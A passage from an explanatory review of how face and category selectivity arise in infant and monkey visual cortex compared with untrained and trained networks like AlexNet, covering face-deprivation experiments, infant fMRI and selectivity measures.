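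The newborn layout has some of the features that proved useful in the Johns Hopkins controls. It preserves the positions of things in the image, and its areas form a sequence. In a third monkey, scanned at 110 days, later areas preferred coarser detail than earlier ones, which suggests that neurons in the later areas respond to larger regions of the image, as units do after pooling. This supports Bonner's suggestion as it applies to the general wiring.

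Face patches, the clusters in IT that respond more to faces than to objects, did not appear until the monkeys were about 200 days old. However, the area where one of them later formed already represented mainly the centre of gaze.

### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues tested whether face patches depend on experience by raising three macaques whose human carers always wore welders' masks. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. They saw faces only in test images, and only once they were at least 90 days old. The researchers used four normally raised macaques as controls.

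By 200 days, the controls had stable face patches, while the deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent ones or none. The researchers measured consistency by correlating response patterns across scanning sessions, after leaving out voxels that responded to objects.

| Correlation across sessions | Control monkeys | Face-deprived monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Faces compared with objects | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Hands compared with objects | 0.26 | 0.65 |

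The deprived monkeys had regions for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. The deprivation had therefore affected a single category and left the general layout intact.

Eye tracking showed that the control monkeys looked at faces more than hands well before their face patches appeared, while the deprived monkeys looked more at hands. Arcaro and colleagues propose that infants learn to look at whatever matters in their surroundings. When an animal looks directly at faces, it repeatedly activates the part of IT that represents the centre of gaze. Connections there strengthen with use, and competition among them groups neurons with similar preferences. This would explain how face patches form in the same places in every normal monkey without an inborn template of a face.

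Critics reply that the monkeys may have been born with face-selective neurons and lost them for lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues answer that a predisposition that needs experience to survive is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. But the difference matters for a comparison with untrained networks, which depends on what is present before any experience. The experiment can't show whether the deprived monkeys had face-selective neurons at birth, because they were at least 151 days old when researchers first scanned them with images of faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that their face regions remained weaker than normal even after they later saw faces. That could mean they had missed a critical period, but it doesn't show what was there at birth either.

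*Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2024) avoided long deprivation by using week-old chicks that had never seen a face. Of 540 neurons, 43 responded selectively to three dots arranged like two eyes and a beak. When the researchers shuffled the data, about 20 neurons passed the same test by chance. The excess is statistically significant, but roughly half of the 43 could be false positives. Another 39 neurons responded selectively to the beak alone. The study is good evidence for some inborn tuning to simple patterns, though bird brains have no direct counterpart of the primate face areas.

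The behavioural evidence is also disputed. *Face processing in animal models*, a review, reports that Japanese macaques raised without seeing faces still preferred faces. But Arcaro and colleagues noted that in the original study, the preference was not statistically significant in the deprived animals.

### Infants compared with trained and untrained networks

Rhodri Cusack's group at Trinity College Dublin has compared human infants directly with trained and untrained networks. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, analysed fMRI data from 101 awake infants at about two months, 44 at nine months and 17 adults. The infants saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces to test a broader range of things.

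RSA showed that the ventral stream already grouped pictures by category at two months, even after controlling for size, elongation, colour and compactness. The distinction between animate and inanimate things became much clearer with age. Its correlation with the brain data rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

Early visual cortex was the most mature region at two months. Its pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.79 with that of adults, compared with 0.58 for the higher ventral areas and only 0.12 for an object-selective region on the side of the brain. Categories therefore appeared in the higher ventral areas before this intermediate region had matured, so the visual system does not simply develop one stage at a time.

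The researchers then compared the brain data with three versions of AlexNet: one untrained, one trained with labels and one trained without them. Early visual cortex in infants resembled the untrained network more than early visual cortex in adults did. But the network trained with labels matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age, and the network trained without labels gave similar results.

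This is the most direct evidence against treating an untrained network as a model of an infant's visual cortex. The researchers subtracted each voxel's average response within each scanning run, which should prevent the kind of shared response profile that made Leutenegger's first V1 analysis misleading. However, they tested AlexNet only at its ordinary width and did not fit an encoding model, so the result doesn't show how well a very wide untrained network would perform.

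The trained network's advantage also doesn't prove that the infants had learned the relevant features. Training gives a network features that suit natural images, but evolution could have given the brain similar features. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open how much the infants learned in two months and how much was present at birth.

Other infant studies have the same difficulty, because even very young participants have already had visual experience. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, published in July 2026, found scene-selective responses in all three known scene regions within the first nine months. Infants under five months old also responded more to scenes than to the control images, so this preference doesn't depend on crawling or walking. The study concludes that the preference needs at most a few weeks of passive visual experience, but this doesn't show that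 it can develop without any.

The choice of comparison images matters too. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) describes regions in infants aged four to six months that responded more to films of faces than to films of natural environments. Arcaro and colleagues counter that such early regions respond equally well to faces and objects, so they may prefer simpler features, such as curves.

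### Face-selective units in untrained networks

An untrained network has had no visual experience, so it can show whether wiring alone could produce a preference for faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested 100 copies of AlexNet, each with different random weights. They used images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for properties such as brightness and contrast.

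They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other class. About 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer, or 0.6%, met this criterion. These units also preferred faces in new sets of images and responded much less to scrambled faces. A classifier that used only the face-selective units could tell faces from other images nearly as well as one that used the whole layer.

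To measure the strength of the preference, Baek and colleagues divided the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and to other images by the typical spread of its responses:

FSI = (R_face − R_other) / √[(σ²_face + σ²_other)/2]

For example, a unit with average responses of 6 to faces and 4 to other images, and a standard deviation of 4 for both, has an index of 0.5. On average, the face-selective units had index values comparable to those of neurons in monkey IT.

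But "face-selective" can describe a weak preference. The researchers used 200 images per class, so a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough to pass their significance threshold. If responses follow a normal distribution, a unit that barely passes would respond more to a randomly chosen face than to a randomly chosen flower about 59% of the time. Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman (2022) note that the "face neurons" of monkeys are not perfectly selective either, since they also respond to some extent to clocks, fruits and single eyes.

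The untrained networks did not especially favour faces. Among the units that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. They also found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, mostly those with simple, distinctive shapes. With tens of thousands of random units, almost any such shape will have a few that prefer it. A very wide random layer may help an encoding model for much the same reason.

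Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, examined how much such counts depend on the measure by applying four common measures of face selectivity to individual units in a network trained on faces and objects. One measure classified up to 20% of units as face-selective, while the other three classified at most 3%. From the middle layers onward, the measures agreed less in an untrained network than in a trained one. This makes the exact number of face-selective units in an untrained network hard to interpret, though it doesn't refute Baek and colleagues.

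Baek and colleagues also trained their networks. Face selectivity fell when the training images contained no recognisable faces, and rose when they included a labelled category of faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, 2021) similarly removed all images containing faces from AlexNet's training set. The network still developed face-selective units and could tell faces apart, but the units were less specific to faces.

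These results can be compatible with the absence of face patches in deprived monkeys, because fMRI detects clusters of neurons and can easily miss scattered ones. If 1% of the neurons in a voxel respond twice as strongly to faces as to objects, and the rest respond equally to both, the voxel's response will be only 1% higher to faces than to objects, which would be very hard to detect. The deprived monkeys may have had a few scattered face-selective neurons, as an untrained network does, but lacked the experience needed to group them into patches.

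Baek and colleagues also cite studies that found face-selective regions in the ventral stream of people blind since birth, but these findings are harder to interpret. Blind people know faces through touch and voices, so they have some experience of them. Their visual cortex may also develop differently. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeing affects how the visual cortex works with the rest of the brain.

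### How a newborn's cortex differs from a random network

A newborn's connections are far more orderly than the random weights of an untrained network. Arcaro and Livingstone attribute the maps they found to molecular signals that guide growing axons towards their targets and to neural activity that sorts the connections. Before birth, much of this activity is spontaneous. When neighbouring cells in the retina fire together, the cortex can learn which inputs come from nearby cells without any visual input.

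So a brain can learn before it has any visual experience. In this respect, a newborn may have more in common with the transformer that Shinnick and colleagues trained on bracket sequences before showing it photographs than with the Johns Hopkins networks. In *Brain structural and functional connectivity converge prenatally but diverge after birth*, Wu (2026) found that brain activity in human fetuses and newborns came to follow the physical wiring more closely around the time of birth, with visual areas among the fastest to change. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that genes may control even the growth of wiring that looks random.

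Convolution is a poor description of how the cortex is wired. Each neuron has its own connections, and there is no known way for it to copy the strengths of those connections from another neuron, as a shared filter would require. Baek and colleagues suggest that the cortex may approximate convolution by repeating similar groups of neurons across its map of the visual field. The approximation can only be rough, because in the 110-day-old monkey the parts of the map near the centre of gaze responded best to finer detail than the outer parts did.

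Sharing filters across positions matters most when a network uses pooling, since Novak and colleagues showed that it changes the kernel of an extremely wide random network only in that case. If every position had its own random filters, pooling would combine unrelated responses, so the cortex would need some other process, before or after birth, to bring together neurons with matching preferences. An untrained network with pooling and separate filters at each position would therefore be a fairer model of a newborn's cortex than the expansion model.

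The Johns Hopkins team also scored its networks against brains with years of visual experience, so the scores don't show whether the networks resemble a brain at the start of life. If they do, they should trail a trained network by less when compared with infant brains than with adult brains. O'Doherty and colleagues have made their tables of similarities public, so researchers could test this with a very wide untrained network. They would have to use RSA, since the study's 36 pictures are far too few to fit an encoding model with thousands of features.
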